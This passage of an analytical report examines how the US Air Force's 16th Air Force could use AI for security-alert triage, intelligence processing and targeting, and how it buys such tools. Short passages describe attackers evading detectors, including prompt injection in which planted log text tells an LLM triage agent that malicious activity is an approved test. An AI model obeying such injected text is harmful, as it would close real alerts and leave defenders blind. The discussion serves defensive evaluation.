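The Air Force gets as many alerts in thirty hours as Sophos did in those six months. Sophos had also removed duplicates and applied filters before AACT scored the alerts, which is partly why one in seven or eight was worth investigating. Finding one in 100,000 is much harder. A 61% cut would still leave the Air Force with 975,000 alerts a day, which would take about 2,000 shifts to review at a minute each. The command needs a cut of well over 99%, and AACT's results don't show that scoring can safely achieve that.

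The method also needs a long record of careful decisions. ELICSAR, which stores the Air Force's security data, would be a natural place to assemble one, as long as the monitoring teams recorded why they closed each alert. The model will learn any blind spots the analysts have. These may then get worse, because once the software closes a type of alert by itself, people stop making the decisions that could correct them.

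### Looking for unusual alerts

Anomaly detection, which needs no past verdicts, can work on alerts as well as network traffic, by picking out unusual combinations of alerts. The military was interested in this before Hensley's request. In 2023 the head of Army Cyber Command, Lt. Gen. Maria Barrett, wanted software to look for anomalous data across the network to find adversaries sooner, according to Demarest (2023), in *US cyber leaders look to AI to augment network activities*. Barrett compared this to flying on autopilot, though the software, unlike an autopilot, faces adversaries who try to deceive it.

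Yang and colleagues found some support for looking at rare combinations of alerts. They scored each computer each day by how unusual its mix of alerts was, and all three successful attacks they could test were among the outliers. Three attacks are too few to estimate a detection rate, and many harmless events are also rare. For example, a squadron that arrives for an exercise brings new computers and new traffic, and a model trained on data from a quiet month at the base would score all of it as unusual.

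### Language models that investigate

The newest method uses an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps using software tools, to imitate the work of a junior analyst. The agent reads an alert, searches the logs, looks up the addresses and writes a verdict with reasons. For the supply-office computer, it might check who was logged in, whether a backup was due and whether any other machine had contacted the same address.

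A model that can't look things up is of little use for sorting alerts. *CT0* tested one that ranked groups of alerts from little more than the name of the rule and a rough count. When analysts had time to review only a quarter of the groups, the model's top picks included 6.0% of the groups linked to attacks, compared with 42.4% when the groups were sorted by number of alerts. Picking at random would have included about 25%, so the model tended to rank attacks below other alerts.

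Access to the logs doesn't solve the problem by itself. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded traffic through a working monitoring system and gave language models 1,247 alerts to investigate, 225 of them from a simulated attack. They tried five common methods of organising the model's work, and each missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. When a model's searches returned nothing, four of the five methods dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts, as if finding no records meant that nothing had happened. Telling the model to review its own work made the results worse. In one method, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong.

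The team then designed AIDA to address these failures. One agent investigates an alert and commits to a verdict, and a second challenges that verdict without seeing the first agent's private reasoning. A third agent judges, requiring stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it, and can ask the other two for more evidence. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and escalated 18.4% of all alerts. *CORTEX* (2025) also reports fewer false positives from several cooperating agents than from one.

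AIDA's test result is impressive, but its escalations would be far less reliable if attacks were rarer. Its figures imply that it wrongly escalated about 12 of 1,022 harmless alerts, or 1.2%. Because 18% of the alerts in the test were attacks, about 95% of its escalations were real. If only 25 of 2.5 million daily alerts were real, the same design would send analysts nearly 30,000 harmless alerts a day, and about one escalation in 1,200 would be genuine. The simplest of the other five methods wrongly escalated only about one harmless alert in the test, but it missed 91 of the 225 attack alerts, more than AIDA did.

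The benchmark is also easier than it looks. Two detection rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A one-line instruction to escalate every alert from those two rules would have outperformed AIDA with no false alarms, though someone would have had to know beforehand that those rules flagged only attacks. Nearly all the attack alerts came from noisy scanning of a website, so the test is weak evidence of how AIDA would handle a patient foreign intruder using a stolen password. The main model was GPT-4.1, from April 2025, and newer models may well do better.

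Time and money are smaller obstacles than one might expect. *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (2025) calls existing language-model methods too slow for real-time use because they take three to five seconds an alert. At 29 alerts a second, that means working on about 90 to 145 at once, which would take a lot of hardware but is possible. Tsegai and colleagues put the cost at 1.6 to 10.9 cents an alert, or roughly $15 million to $100 million a year for all 2.5 million alerts a day. The top of that range is not far below the whole purchasing line that includes IDCS. If grouping first reduced the alerts to 74,000 a day, the cost would fall to about $1,200 to $8,000 a day.

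### Agents and analysts in a working centre

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent in daily use at a university's security centre. Two researchers spent fourteen months there as analysts and built the agent around the work they found. It ran on a computer inside the centre, so sensitive data never left, and it could read the centre's systems but not change them. Both features would suit a military network. During the final months, six experienced analysts used it on 108 real tickets.

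The analysts kept at least some of the agent's text in 91% of their closing reports and agreed with its verdict in 67%. The disagreement came largely from local knowledge that the agent lacked. The agent marked 40 tickets as uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 involved a service that opens a tunnel from a private computer to the internet, which the analysts knew students set up all the time. On an air base the same tunnel might be an emergency, and a model trained on campus data could wrongly dismiss it.

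Analysts barely used the agent in its first month, when it reported its findings as text, because they would have had to repeat each search to check them. Use rose quickly once the researchers made it attach screenshots of the pages it had consulted. Banstola and colleagues estimate that the agent saved its heaviest users 30–50% of the time per ticket, but this relies on the analysts' own estimates of how long the work takes by hand, and the analysts chose which tickets to give it. Because nobody independently checked the verdicts, the study is weak evidence that the tool is accurate, though it is good evidence that staff will accept such a tool.

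Other measurements of speed fall in a similar range. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which analysts with AI help worked 22–26% faster, while experts were about 26% slower on one response task. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024), an earlier Microsoft study, found that centres that adopted the company's AI assistant resolved incidents in about 30% less time, but it could not establish that the assistant was the cause. Savings of this size fall far short of what the command needs, because analysts working a third faster still couldn't get through 2.5 million alerts a day. The large gains come from alerts that no person has to look at.

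A second Microsoft study measured that effect directly. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, had 167 professional analysts each judge 25 emails from messages that Microsoft staff had reported as suspicious. One group worked unaided. Another saw the verdicts and explanations of Microsoft's AI agent, with the emails it had flagged as malicious at the top. A third saw the emails in the same order but did not know that AI was involved. When Bono counted only the emails that the agent would pass to a person, the group that saw the verdicts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the unaided group. About 83% of that gain came from the shorter, reordered queue, and the rest came from the verdicts and explanations.

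The 6.5-fold gain came under favorable conditions, since the agent had made no errors on those emails. With a less accurate agent and more malicious mail, the gain was about threefold. The gain grows as the share of malicious mail shrinks, so a military queue full of harmless alerts could in principle benefit even more, but only if the agent stayed as accurate there.

### Analysts who trust the software too much

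Bono also planted errors to see whether people would catch them, and found that analysts checked the agent's verdicts when it called an email malicious but tended to accept them when it called one harmless. When the agent wrongly called a malicious email harmless, analysts who saw its verdict missed the email 46% of the time, versus 17% for analysts working unaided. When it wrongly called a harmless email malicious, there was no significant difference.

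This undermines the usual reassurance that a human in the loop will catch the AI's mistakes. People in the trial were worst at catching missed attacks, which are the mistakes that matter most in triage. Staff at security centres seem to be aware of the danger, as *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) found that over-reliance was a central concern among them.

Bono concludes that analysts should stop reviewing what the agent dismisses, since they mostly agree with it and their time is better spent elsewhere. This is sensible for phishing reports but harder to accept on an Air Force network, where a careful intruder would hope to have their alerts dismissed. Banstola and colleagues' results are a little more encouraging, because their analysts overruled the agent in a third of cases. But those analysts were experienced volunteers with only a few tickets a day. An analyst on a night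 shift with hundreds of alerts to clear might mostly agree with the agent, as Bono's did.

### Missed attacks, changing networks and attackers who adapt

A good way to test whether the software misses attacks is to have a friendly team regularly stage attacks on the network and count how many of the resulting alerts the software wrongly closes. Checking a random sample of closed alerts would be simpler, but it is almost useless when attacks are this rare. If the software wrongly closed one real alert a day, an inspector who checked 1,000 randomly chosen closed alerts every day would find one about every seven years.

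One attack often sets off several alerts, which gives analysts more than one chance to notice it. The database intrusion at the supercomputing centre set off 1,101. But Yang and colleagues also describe someone using an internal account to mine cryptocurrency, which raised only one alert. Four of the eleven successful attacks in their data raised no relevant network alert, and users, administrators or other tools discovered them. A triage system can't find an attack that raises no alert, which is a fair argument for the sensors, the other half of Hensley's request.

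Networks also change, and a model that has learned last year's normal activity gets worse without anyone noticing. Turcotte and colleagues base their scores on analysts' recent decisions, so that the model adapts without frequent retraining. This works as long as analysts keep making enough decisions about each type of alert. Tests tend not to reveal the problem. Axelsson pointed out that in the evaluation based partly on Air Force traffic, the organisers varied the attacks between training and testing but not the background traffic. Detection rates for unfamiliar attacks fell sharply, while false alarm rates stayed flat, perhaps only because the harmless traffic hadn't changed.

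Attackers deliberately adapt to defenses. Axelsson described how an intruder could slowly teach an anomaly detector to treat illegitimate activity as ordinary, and recalled the old burglars' advice to try an alarm during working hours, when the guards are used to false ones. A modern intruder could set off thousands of trivial alerts of one type until analysts, or a model trained on their decisions, began to close them all.

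Language models add a new weakness called prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in text that the model reads. Attackers control much of what ends up in a log, including file names and web requests, and could use it to tell the model that their activity is an approved test. Giving the agent read-only access, as Banstola and colleagues did, prevents a fooled agent from damaging anything, but it could still close the alert.

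### Better rules or more AI

Teuwen and Zambon doubt that AI triage is the right place to start. They call it an "end of pipe" solution that takes in huge numbers of alerts and often fails because the alerts are poor. In their data on about 290,000 versions of detection rules, a minority of rules caused most of the alerts and the vast majority never fired. The noisy rules tended to look for an indirect sign of an attack, fail to distinguish an attempt from a success, or fire repeatedly without limit. Engineers could fix many of these faults with the software they already had. The team applied its principles at the commercial centre and reduced the workload while keeping coverage.

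Other studies support the point, including some that were not designed to test it. In the benchmark on which five language-model methods failed, three rules produced 981 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, and one of those rules fired whenever somebody logged in to email successfully. Turning off the three rules would have removed 79% of all the alerts, including three of the 225 attack alerts. At the supercomputing centre, more than a third of the benign triggers were notices unrelated to attacks, such as reports of failed logging.

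Fixing rules can only help so much. A rule that matches a general sign of malicious activity catches new variants of an attack but also produces more noise, and Teuwen and Zambon found a trade-off between narrowing such rules and keeping coverage. The work is also slow. Yang and colleagues needed two of the centre's analysts to go through the alerts category by category, and still could not explain about 24% of them. Even if better rules removed nine-tenths of the Air Force's alerts, reviewing the remaining 250,000 a day at a minute each would fill about 520 eight-hour shifts. The command would still need automatic triage, but for a cleaner and much smaller queue. Fixing the noisiest rules first looks like the better use of money, followed by grouping alerts and then using agents for what is left.

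How far this applies to the Air Force depends on which rules produce its 2.5 million alerts, and the Air Force has not published a breakdown. It also does not appear to have published any test of AI triage on its own network, although the Army has turned to AI agents for similar work. Hensley told Breaking Defense in 2024 that the Air Force had not yet added AI to ELICSAR. Two years later, Guzman's official account of the command's defences described the threat from advanced AI but gave no figures for alerts sorted, hours saved or attacks missed.

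## AI in the command's intelligence and targeting work

In the command's other two priorities, targeting and the Distributed Common Ground System (DCGS), a limited number of people also have more data than they can look at, mostly drone video, photographs and intercepted signals. A mistake in analyzing it can get someone killed. AI already does some of the analysis well, especially spotting objects in images, but working out what the objects mean is still largely a job for people.

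### From a drone video to an intelligence report

The Distributed Common Ground System (DCGS) began in 1992 as a set of 27 transportable shelters and is now a worldwide network of sites. Some sites handle every kind of intelligence, while others mostly analyse intercepted signals, according to Air Combat Command's *Air Force Distributed Common Ground System* (2025). The 16th Air Force's 480th ISR Wing leads the operation, with help from National Guard and Reserve units. The U.S. Air Force's page of the same name lists the U-2 spy plane and the RQ-4 and MQ-9 drones among the system's data sources.

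When the commander of US air forces in Europe wants to know whether an air-defence battery near a border is about to move, the request goes from the commander's air operations center, through a liaison team, to a DCGS analysis team of about 15 airmen. Until around 2020 the Air Force organised this work by aircraft or sensor, so a team would have reported whatever one drone's camera could see. Teams now start from a problem, such as what Russia intends in southern Ukraine, and draw on any source that helps. Lt. Gen. Kennedy, then the command's head, described this change at a 2022 panel, according to an Air Force Association (AFA) transcript. Software can suggest which aircraft could answer the question and when, but a commander still has to set the priorities, because a drone watching the battery can't watch anything else.

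The next step is collection, in which an MQ-9 films the battery while another aircraft records its radio traffic. Detection software could alert the crew when a truck leaves, so they can follow it with the camera. The software can't recover anything the camera missed because of cloud or trees.

Processing makes the raw data usable. Computers attach a time and place to each frame of video and decode the radio signals, and AI can then transcribe the speech and translate it. Errors accumulate over these last two steps. If transcription preserves 95% of the important details and translation preserves 95% of those, only about 90% reach the analyst intact. A lost "not" or a wrong number can reverse the meaning. Linguists still have to deal with dialect, code words and jokes, and should listen again to any passage that a conclusion depends on.

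Analysts then examine the images, which the Air Force calls exploitation. An object-detection model, trained on many labelled pictures, draws a box around anything that looks like a missile launcher and gives it a score. It can process ten hours of empty road without the lapses in attention that a bored analyst might have. *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes Paul Damchik, a senior technical adviser to Army intelligence, who said that automated target recognition had "really earned its place" and taken a huge burden off analysts. Damchik gave no error rates. These models usually do worse on scenes unlike their training pictures, such as launchers under snow or new camouflage, so an analyst has to check whether the box contains a launcher, a decoy or a timber lorry.

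The harder step is to combine the sources and say what the battery is doing. Software can link a radio call to a vehicle in the video because both came from the same place at the same minute. How much the second source adds depends on whether it is independent of the first. If *M* means that a building is military, and *A* and *B* are two independent pieces of evidence, then:

$$\frac{P(M \mid A,B)}{P(\text{not } M \mid A,B)} = \frac{P(M)}{P(\text{not } M)} \times \frac{P(A \mid M)}{P(A \mid \text{not } M)} \times \frac{P(B \mid M)}{P(B \mid \text{not } M)}$$

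Suppose one in ten buildings in an area is military, and two pieces of evidence about one building are each nine times as likely if it is military as if it is not. If the two pieces are independent, the first raises the probability that the building is military to 50%, and the second raises it to 90%. If both come from the same old report, the second adds nothing and the probability should stay at 50%, but a program that counts them separately will still put it at 90%. To avoid this error, someone has to trace each piece of evidence back to its origin, and AI can help with that only if the records include the origin.

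Damchik said that automated analysis "doesn't exist today" in the intelligence community, despite continual overpromising. He thought AI could speed up research and searches, but that analysis was partly an art. His remarks are useful evidence of what military intelligence was using in November 2026, but weaker evidence of what the newest models could do, since he cited no test of them.

The last step is distribution. A language model can draft the report in the required format and prepare a shorter version for a busy commander. An analyst needs to check each statement against its source and make sure the draft hasn't changed "possibly preparing to move" to "preparing to move". Someone with release authority must also decide which allies may see the report.

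The Air Force does not appear to have published a list of which of these steps DCGS has automated, or how accurate the tools are. Its leaders have long wanted help. At the 2022 panel, Brig. Gen. Greg Gagnon, then the Space Force's intelligence chief, said that the services collected plenty of data but needed more "sense making". He believed in AI but called himself a realist, and expected it to help people keep up with the growing volume of data rather than allow the services to cut staff.

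### Finding and checking targets

The command's part in targeting is mostly to identify, locate and assess possible targets. If the commander in Europe wanted the option of striking the battery, analysts would first have to establish what it was, what the enemy would lose without it and which civilians were nearby. They would then produce "mensurated" coordinates, which are measured precisely from imagery and corrected for factors such as ground height. Precision matters because a bomb guided to a coordinate will hit whatever is there. Gagnon said these coordinates generally came from someone like a 26-year-old staff sergeant, which he cited as a sign of how much the service trusts its people.

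In deliberate targeting, planners choose from targets that analysts have studied in advance, sometimes starting years before a war. Dynamic targeting is for targets that appear or move too late to be included in the plan. Air Force doctrine covers both, along with "reachback", or support from units far from the fighting, according to the service's *3-60 Summary of Key Changes*. AI's speed is most valuable in dynamic targeting, because a target may leave within the hour. For deliberate targets, using AI to compare every old file with recent images and flag those that no longer match could matter more than speed.

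*Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) described a 230-page Pentagon manual on target development, which warned that careless targeting could damage the strategic position of the United States and its allies.

The 16th Air Force supplies much of the intelligence for air strikes, and Kennedy singled out three of its wings, the 70th, 363rd and 480th, for this work. The commander running the campaign normally decides whether to strike. The command is closer to the decision in cyber operations, because its own joint headquarters plans and directs them. Kennedy said coordinates are little use in cyber operations. Analysts need to know which networks an adversary uses, which network addresses it occupies and how to get in. AI could help map these networks, but someone must still judge whether a server that runs a radar also serves a hospital.

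### Systems in use and on trial

The best-known system is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which displays military data on a digital map. ABC 17 News reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated how it can identify possible targets and move them into a "workflow" for leaders to consider. People had previously needed eight or nine systems to do this. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that Maven was in every combatant command, the joint headquarters that run US operations, and that the Pentagon planned to give it stable funding as a "program of record". DCGS supports most of those headquarters, so some of its reports probably inform decisions people make in Maven.

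The Air Force is also testing AI for battle management, which includes deciding which aircraft should deal with which target. It held one of its DASH experiments, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, in July 2025 and another in May 2026. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that Col. John Ohlund, who leads the team behind the experiments, said AI systems had offered thousands of solutions to the problems. An operator with two minutes to choose could review only a few of them, so the software's value depends on whether its top few options are good and whether the operator can see why. Separately, Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, is managing what Defense One called a "nascent" effort to add AI to the system that air operations centers use.

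Tucker (2026) reported in *Will airmen trust AI?* that making leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents would require new doctrine, training and permissions.

Three smaller projects in 2026 relate more directly to DCGS or the data it shares. The 16th Air Force ran none of them, but its airmen will probably use at least two.

**J-Hack.** Nearly 100 airmen, civilian officials and contractors spent 27–30 January 2026 writing software for DCGS problems, according to Blumenstein's *Coding event sparks innovation, delivers C2ISR solutions*. Air Combat Command sponsored the event, according to a photo caption that DVIDS published under the same title in April 2026. A team from Robins Air Force Base, Georgia, built the prototype that Blumenstein describes. The team came from the intelligence division of C3BM, the acquisition office that develops and buys the Air Force's command, control and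 communications systems.

The prototype uses images that target recognition models have already processed to mark dots on a map where something may have changed since earlier reports. If a launcher had left the border battery since last week, a dot might appear where it used to stand. An analyst could then check a few dozen dots instead of comparing hundreds of pictures by eye. However, the prototype depends on what the models detect, so a launcher that they missed both times would never produce a dot. The organisers chose the prototype for further development, a good result for four days' work, though it still needs much more work before crews could use it on missions.

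In August 2026, the Air Force was still doing market research for a "Sensor Agnostic Emulator Trainer", 16 months after it started. The U.S. Air Force's *Sensor Agnostic Emulator and Trainer (SAET)* (2025) shows that a contracting office at Robins, also under C3BM, first approached companies in April 2025 and updated the notice that July. The Air Force went back to industry on 17 August 2026, according to IC News' *Air Force posts SAET RFI*.

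"Sensor agnostic" means the trainer should be able to imitate data from many kinds of sensor. The 2025 version was to start with electronic signals such as radar emissions, intercepted communications and "special signals". It was meant for testing DCGS itself as well as training crews. Camden reported that the 2026 request included 17 technical questions, some about companies' experience with signals intelligence.

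Such a trainer could also help to evaluate AI, although the notices don't mention this use. Unlike on a real mission, the instructors know exactly how many launchers and radio calls are in a simulated feed, so they can count what a student or a program missed. The results would somewhat overstate performance if the simulated signals were cleaner than real ones.

In July 2026, Col. John Ohlund said the Air Force had work for companies that could use AI to tag data for the Advanced Battle Management System, a set of projects to help the Air Force and Space Force share data and make decisions faster (Host, 2026, *Air Force Col. John Ohlund Seeking a Few Good Contractors*). Ohlund, who headed the system's cross-functional team, was speaking in an interview before an industry conference and described future opportunities rather than a specific contract.

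A tag is a label that records what a piece of data is about. If an MQ-9's video of the battery is labelled only with a flight number, a planner who searches for "air-defence launcher" won't find it. AI can analyse the video and add the missing label, which is tedious work for people. Ohlund mentioned medical, air power and planning data as categories. Tagging errors are easy to miss but can matter a good deal, because a wrong tag hides the video from the planner just as a missing one does. The Air Force requested about $1 billion for the whole system in fiscal 2027, up from $871 million, but Host gives no figure for tagging.

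### Speed and the quality of human review

Adm. Brad Cooper, who led US forces in the 2026 war with Iran, said AI tools could cut work that took hours or days to seconds, while humans would "always make final decisions" about what to shoot and when. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) quote him in *Beyond Targeting* and report that, with Maven, an Army corps used 20 people for targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003.

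The comparison measures staffing, not accuracy. Communications and computers also improved over those two decades, so Maven may not account for the whole saving. The saving could make strikes safer if commanders used the spare time for checking. Mitchell reported that Keith Hardiman, the Air Force's deputy chief information officer, described AI in roughly this way, as a means of moving people from low-value tasks to those that need human attention. But commanders could instead use the time to strike more targets.

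Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval might not be enough to ensure control, because AI leaves less time to intervene, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, or one every 86 seconds on average. Twenty reviewers working around the clock, each handling different targets, could have spent about 29 minutes on each one. This is only a rough guide, since analysts may have prepared many of the targets months or years earlier, and nobody has published how long the final reviews took.

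One of the strikes on 28 February 2026 hit a girls' school in Minab, killing at least 157 people, including 120 schoolchildren, according to Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) reported that US officials had confirmed that AI helped analysts identify possible targets in the operation. It is unconfirmed whether AI had any part in choosing the school. A preliminary investigation blamed outdated intelligence, according to Vision of Humanity. The school had shared a compound with a Revolutionary Guard base until 2016. It had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

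Minab is therefore weak evidence that AI misidentifies targets, and much better evidence that a fast process can let an old mistake lead to a strike, whether people or software do the sorting. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* also judged outdated intelligence the more likely cause, and argued that the debate had exposed concerns about the quality of the intelligence. AI that compared the target list with public maps might have flagged the school. The accounts of the strike do not connect it to the 16th Air Force, although DCGS supports operations in the Middle East.

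Experiments elsewhere are only a partial guide to how well people catch AI's mistakes. In Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts were too ready to accept the agent's verdict when it wrongly cleared an email, but not when it wrongly flagged one. The deadly error in targeting is usually wrongly flagging someone or something as a target, so the trial is mildly reassuring. But those analysts could see the whole email, while an officer who approves a target may see only a summary, several steps removed from the original image.

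Neither side can calculate an error rate without records of where AI was involved. When pressed about 2024 strikes in Iraq that reportedly used AI and killed civilians, the Pentagon replied that it could not determine whether AI had been used, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*.

### Pentagon policy on human judgment

The main policy, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official said that the military always kept a human in the loop for critical operational decisions. The directive's standard is looser, because "appropriate" judgment need not mean that a person approves every strike.

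The directive also covers weapons rather than the intelligence that leads to their use. The Air Force calls DCGS a "weapon system", but a program that puts dots on an analyst's map doesn't fire anything, and the directive exempts cyberspace capabilities. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Retired Lt. Gen. David Deptula, who planned air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, distinguishes AI that supports the chain of decisions leading to a strike from AI that controls it, Task & Purpose reported. That distinction is clear in principle but becomes less clear if an officer approves nearly everything the software proposes.

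The policy is also under revision. On 5 June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive, but no new version appears to have become public by early December. The military had reportedly revised its separate targeting doctrine in April without releasing it. SoftwareSeni's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a second-hand account of a Bloomberg report, describes a shift from people starting strikes to people supervising strikes that AI starts. That shift would be hard to reconcile with Cooper's assurance, but outsiders can't check the account without the doctrine's text.

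In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved draft legislation that would write the human-judgment standard into law. The bill would also require ways for operators to intervene, records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a central store of reports on failures and near misses, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The records could supply some of the evidence missing from the argument over speed. NOTUS noted that the bill did not specify what human judgment would involve in practice, such as how long an officer must spend on a target or whether they must see the original image.

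## How the command finds and pays for new tools

When Hensley described the sensors and AI tools he wanted, he had not yet found the money for them. He told Albon that the command could use the Pentagon's normal budget process but wanted to move faster.

The normal process begins when a unit describes something it can't do. Staff at higher headquarters check the need and approve it as a formal requirement, and the Air Force weighs it against its other priorities before sending Congress a budget request. After Congress approves the money, an acquisition office can hold a competition. The services settle most of each request more than a year before the fiscal year starts, so by September 2024 the Air Force had largely settled its fiscal 2026 request. A new need would ordinarily have waited for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. Sensors might still be useful after such a wait, but any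 language model specified in 2024 would have been badly out of date.

### The Phoenix Initiative

The command had started looking for quicker ways to get new tools a year before the interviews. On 1 and 2 August 2023, 17 airmen with information warfare backgrounds and 10 civilians held the first Project Phoenix summit at Lackland, where they met people from industry, universities and government (McGovern, 2023, *First-ever Project Phoenix Summit 2023 aims to enhance Information Warfare*). They looked for weak points in the command's missions and discussed how to fix them. Hensley, then the deputy commander, told them he wanted "some outcomes rather quickly". The group was to meet online every month and in person every quarter.

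Project Phoenix is part of the wider Phoenix Initiative, which a command document calls an "innovation incubator". Leaders pick mid-grade specialists for the project and assign them to a problem for several months at a time, according to SIGNAL Media's *16th Air Force Advances Phoenix Initiative*. Mid-grade staff are a sensible choice because they still use the systems every day and have enough experience to know which faults matter.

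Brian Cook, the command's technical director, led the summit. At the conference where Hensley gave his interviews, Cook described the wider process to DefenseScoop for its article *16th Air Force looking to reevaluate how it generates requirements*. His office sends "data calls" to the command's units, asking what tough problems they have and what research would help. It then tries to put the answers in a form it can share with outsiders. Companies had told the command that they could hear a general briefing about its mission anywhere. They wanted to know the hard problems so they could decide where to spend their own research money. Cook therefore planned classified briefings for a conference that November.

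This openness is important for alert triage because a company that has never seen the command's alerts can't know which harmless activity sets them off.

Some of the problems go to universities instead. In 2023 Cook wanted Air University, the Air Force's own institution, to research questions from the summit and publish the results. The command also works with the University of Texas campuses in San Antonio and El Paso on subjects including malware analysis and the weaknesses of operational technology and internet-connected devices. Cook told SIGNAL Media that academics were eager for research with a practical military use. This work may well improve the command's understanding of attacks on a base's fuel or water systems, but someone still has to develop the published findings into usable tools.

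Cook thought the military led in offensive cyber operations and electromagnetic attack, while industry and universities led in the rest of the command's work. By that account, the command should mostly buy or adapt network defences rather than invent them.

A few of the Phoenix efforts produced only ideas, such as new ways to use equipment the Air Force already had. The command passed others up to the Air Force's chief information officer. Cook told DefenseScoop that most led to contracts through commercial solutions openings, a quick method of buying. The first concerned new ways to train intelligence airmen for cryptologic missions that support special operations forces. He did not name a contractor or give an amount, so it is hard to judge how much the initiative has achieved. His one detailed example did not involve network sensors or alerts.

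His plans for AI were also at an early stage. The command was talking to the Air Force Research Laboratory and intelligence agencies about what they were building. His clearest example of automation was replacing the spreadsheets and slides that staff make by hand with up-to-date dashboards. That would be useful, but it is much easier than finding an intruder.

### Two quicker ways to buy

In a formal competition, the buyer starts with a specification. For an alert-sorting tool, it might set the number of alerts a day, the networks the tool must run on and the share of attacks it may miss, and companies would bid to meet those terms. A commercial solutions opening starts with the problem:

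1. The command publishes a call that describes the problem, such as too many alerts, and leaves the solution open.
2. Companies send short descriptions of a product or an idea.
3. Reviewers judge each one separately, on whether it would work, how much it would help and whether the command can afford it. Because the companies aren't answering a common specification, the reviewers don't have to rank them against one another.
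4. The command asks the promising companies for a demonstration or a full proposal with a price.
5. It negotiates a contract with one company, with several or with none.

Cook said this method gave the command more leeway than other methods and let it sign contracts sooner. The call for an "AI-enabled enterprise security operations center", which closed in April 2026, used it. The method suits AI because the command doesn't have to guess in advance whether the best answer is a language model, a scoring system or better rules.

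The weakness is that proposals can be hard to compare. If each company demonstrates its tool on its own data, the company with the easiest data, such as a set unusually rich in real attacks, will look best. The command could avoid this by testing every finalist's tool on the same week of the command's own recorded alerts, with some staged attacks added. This would take up a little of the time saved but be well worth it.

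The small-business route uses research money that federal law requires large agencies to reserve for small companies. Some of it is reserved for companies that work with a university or another research institution. A company normally gets a small contract to test whether an idea is feasible, then a larger one to build a prototype. If the prototype works, the customer has to find other money to go further.

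In Cook's account, a company first pitches its idea to the command, which looks for "operational sponsorship", meaning a unit that wants the tool and will support the work. The proposal then competes for selection at the Air Force Research Laboratory. The command was also trying to work more closely with AFWERX, the laboratory's innovation arm. Under the programme, a unit could back an attempt at a hard problem and think about adopting the result later. Cook said that the programme was not meant to demand a formal requirement from sponsors or make them maintain a successful product indefinitely, as many people had assumed.

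This makes it much easier for a busy monitoring team to agree. But it also means nobody has promised to pay for a successful prototype, so a good tool can be dropped for lack of a budget.

Both routes suit the AI tools Hensley requested better than the sensors. A triage program could start with one monitoring team on one network, and the command could drop it if it missed staged attacks, but putting IDCS kits on every base requires regular funding in the budget. Software also gets expensive once a whole service depends on it, as the $66.3 million ELICSAR contract shows.

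### Federal laboratory status

On 8 June 2026 the Air Force designated Cook's office a federal defence laboratory for technology transfer, the sharing of research and inventions between the government and outsiders. The command announced this in *Sixteenth Air Force achieves federal technical laboratory status to accelerate innovation* (JBSA News, 2026). The designation concerns legal powers, and the announcement does not mention a new building, research staff or budget.

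The main power is to sign cooperative research and development agreements, in which a federal laboratory and a company or university work on a problem together and agree in advance who will own any inventions. The laboratory can contribute people, equipment and data, but it can't legally pay its partner. A university could use such an agreement to study the command's alert records if the command could release them safely. A sensor manufacturer could lend a device for testing, but the command would need an ordinary contract to buy the device.

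Laboratories can also sign education partnership agreements with schools and universities. Scott Air Force Base's innovation hub, which won the same status, planned one with Southern Illinois University Edwardsville for access to the university's facilities and staff, according to ExecutiveGov's *USAF Approves Scott AFB Innovation Hub as a Defense Lab*. In its announcement, the command mentions matching scholars with its priorities, which would suit this kind of agreement.

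It is unclear how much the designation changes. The command already had cooperative agreements with the two University of Texas campuses, which it had arranged through the department's Technology Executive Office. According to the announcement, it can now "independently coordinate" with institutions. However, the Department of the Air Force says the power to approve technology transfer agreements belongs to its technology executive officer, who also commands the Air Force Research Laboratory. The command may have received some of that power, or it may only be able to negotiate for itself before asking for approval, but either would save time. The announcement names no agreement signed under the new status.

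### The unfunded priorities list

None of these arrangements provides much money. Hensley told Albon that the command would probably seek more through the lists that the military services send Congress each year, perhaps as early as the fiscal 2026 cycle. By law, the services must send these lists after the Pentagon's budget request comes out, naming things they need that the request left out. Congress can pay for an item or ignore it. The command doesn't send Congress a list of its own, so its tools would have had to get onto the Air Force's.

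That year's list was large. Breaking Defense's *Air Force, Space Force seek $16B extra for FY26 ‘unfunded priorities’* put the Air Force's part at $9.95 billion, nearly three times the previous year's $3.5 billion. The full list, the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force FY26 UPL* (2025), divides roughly as follows:

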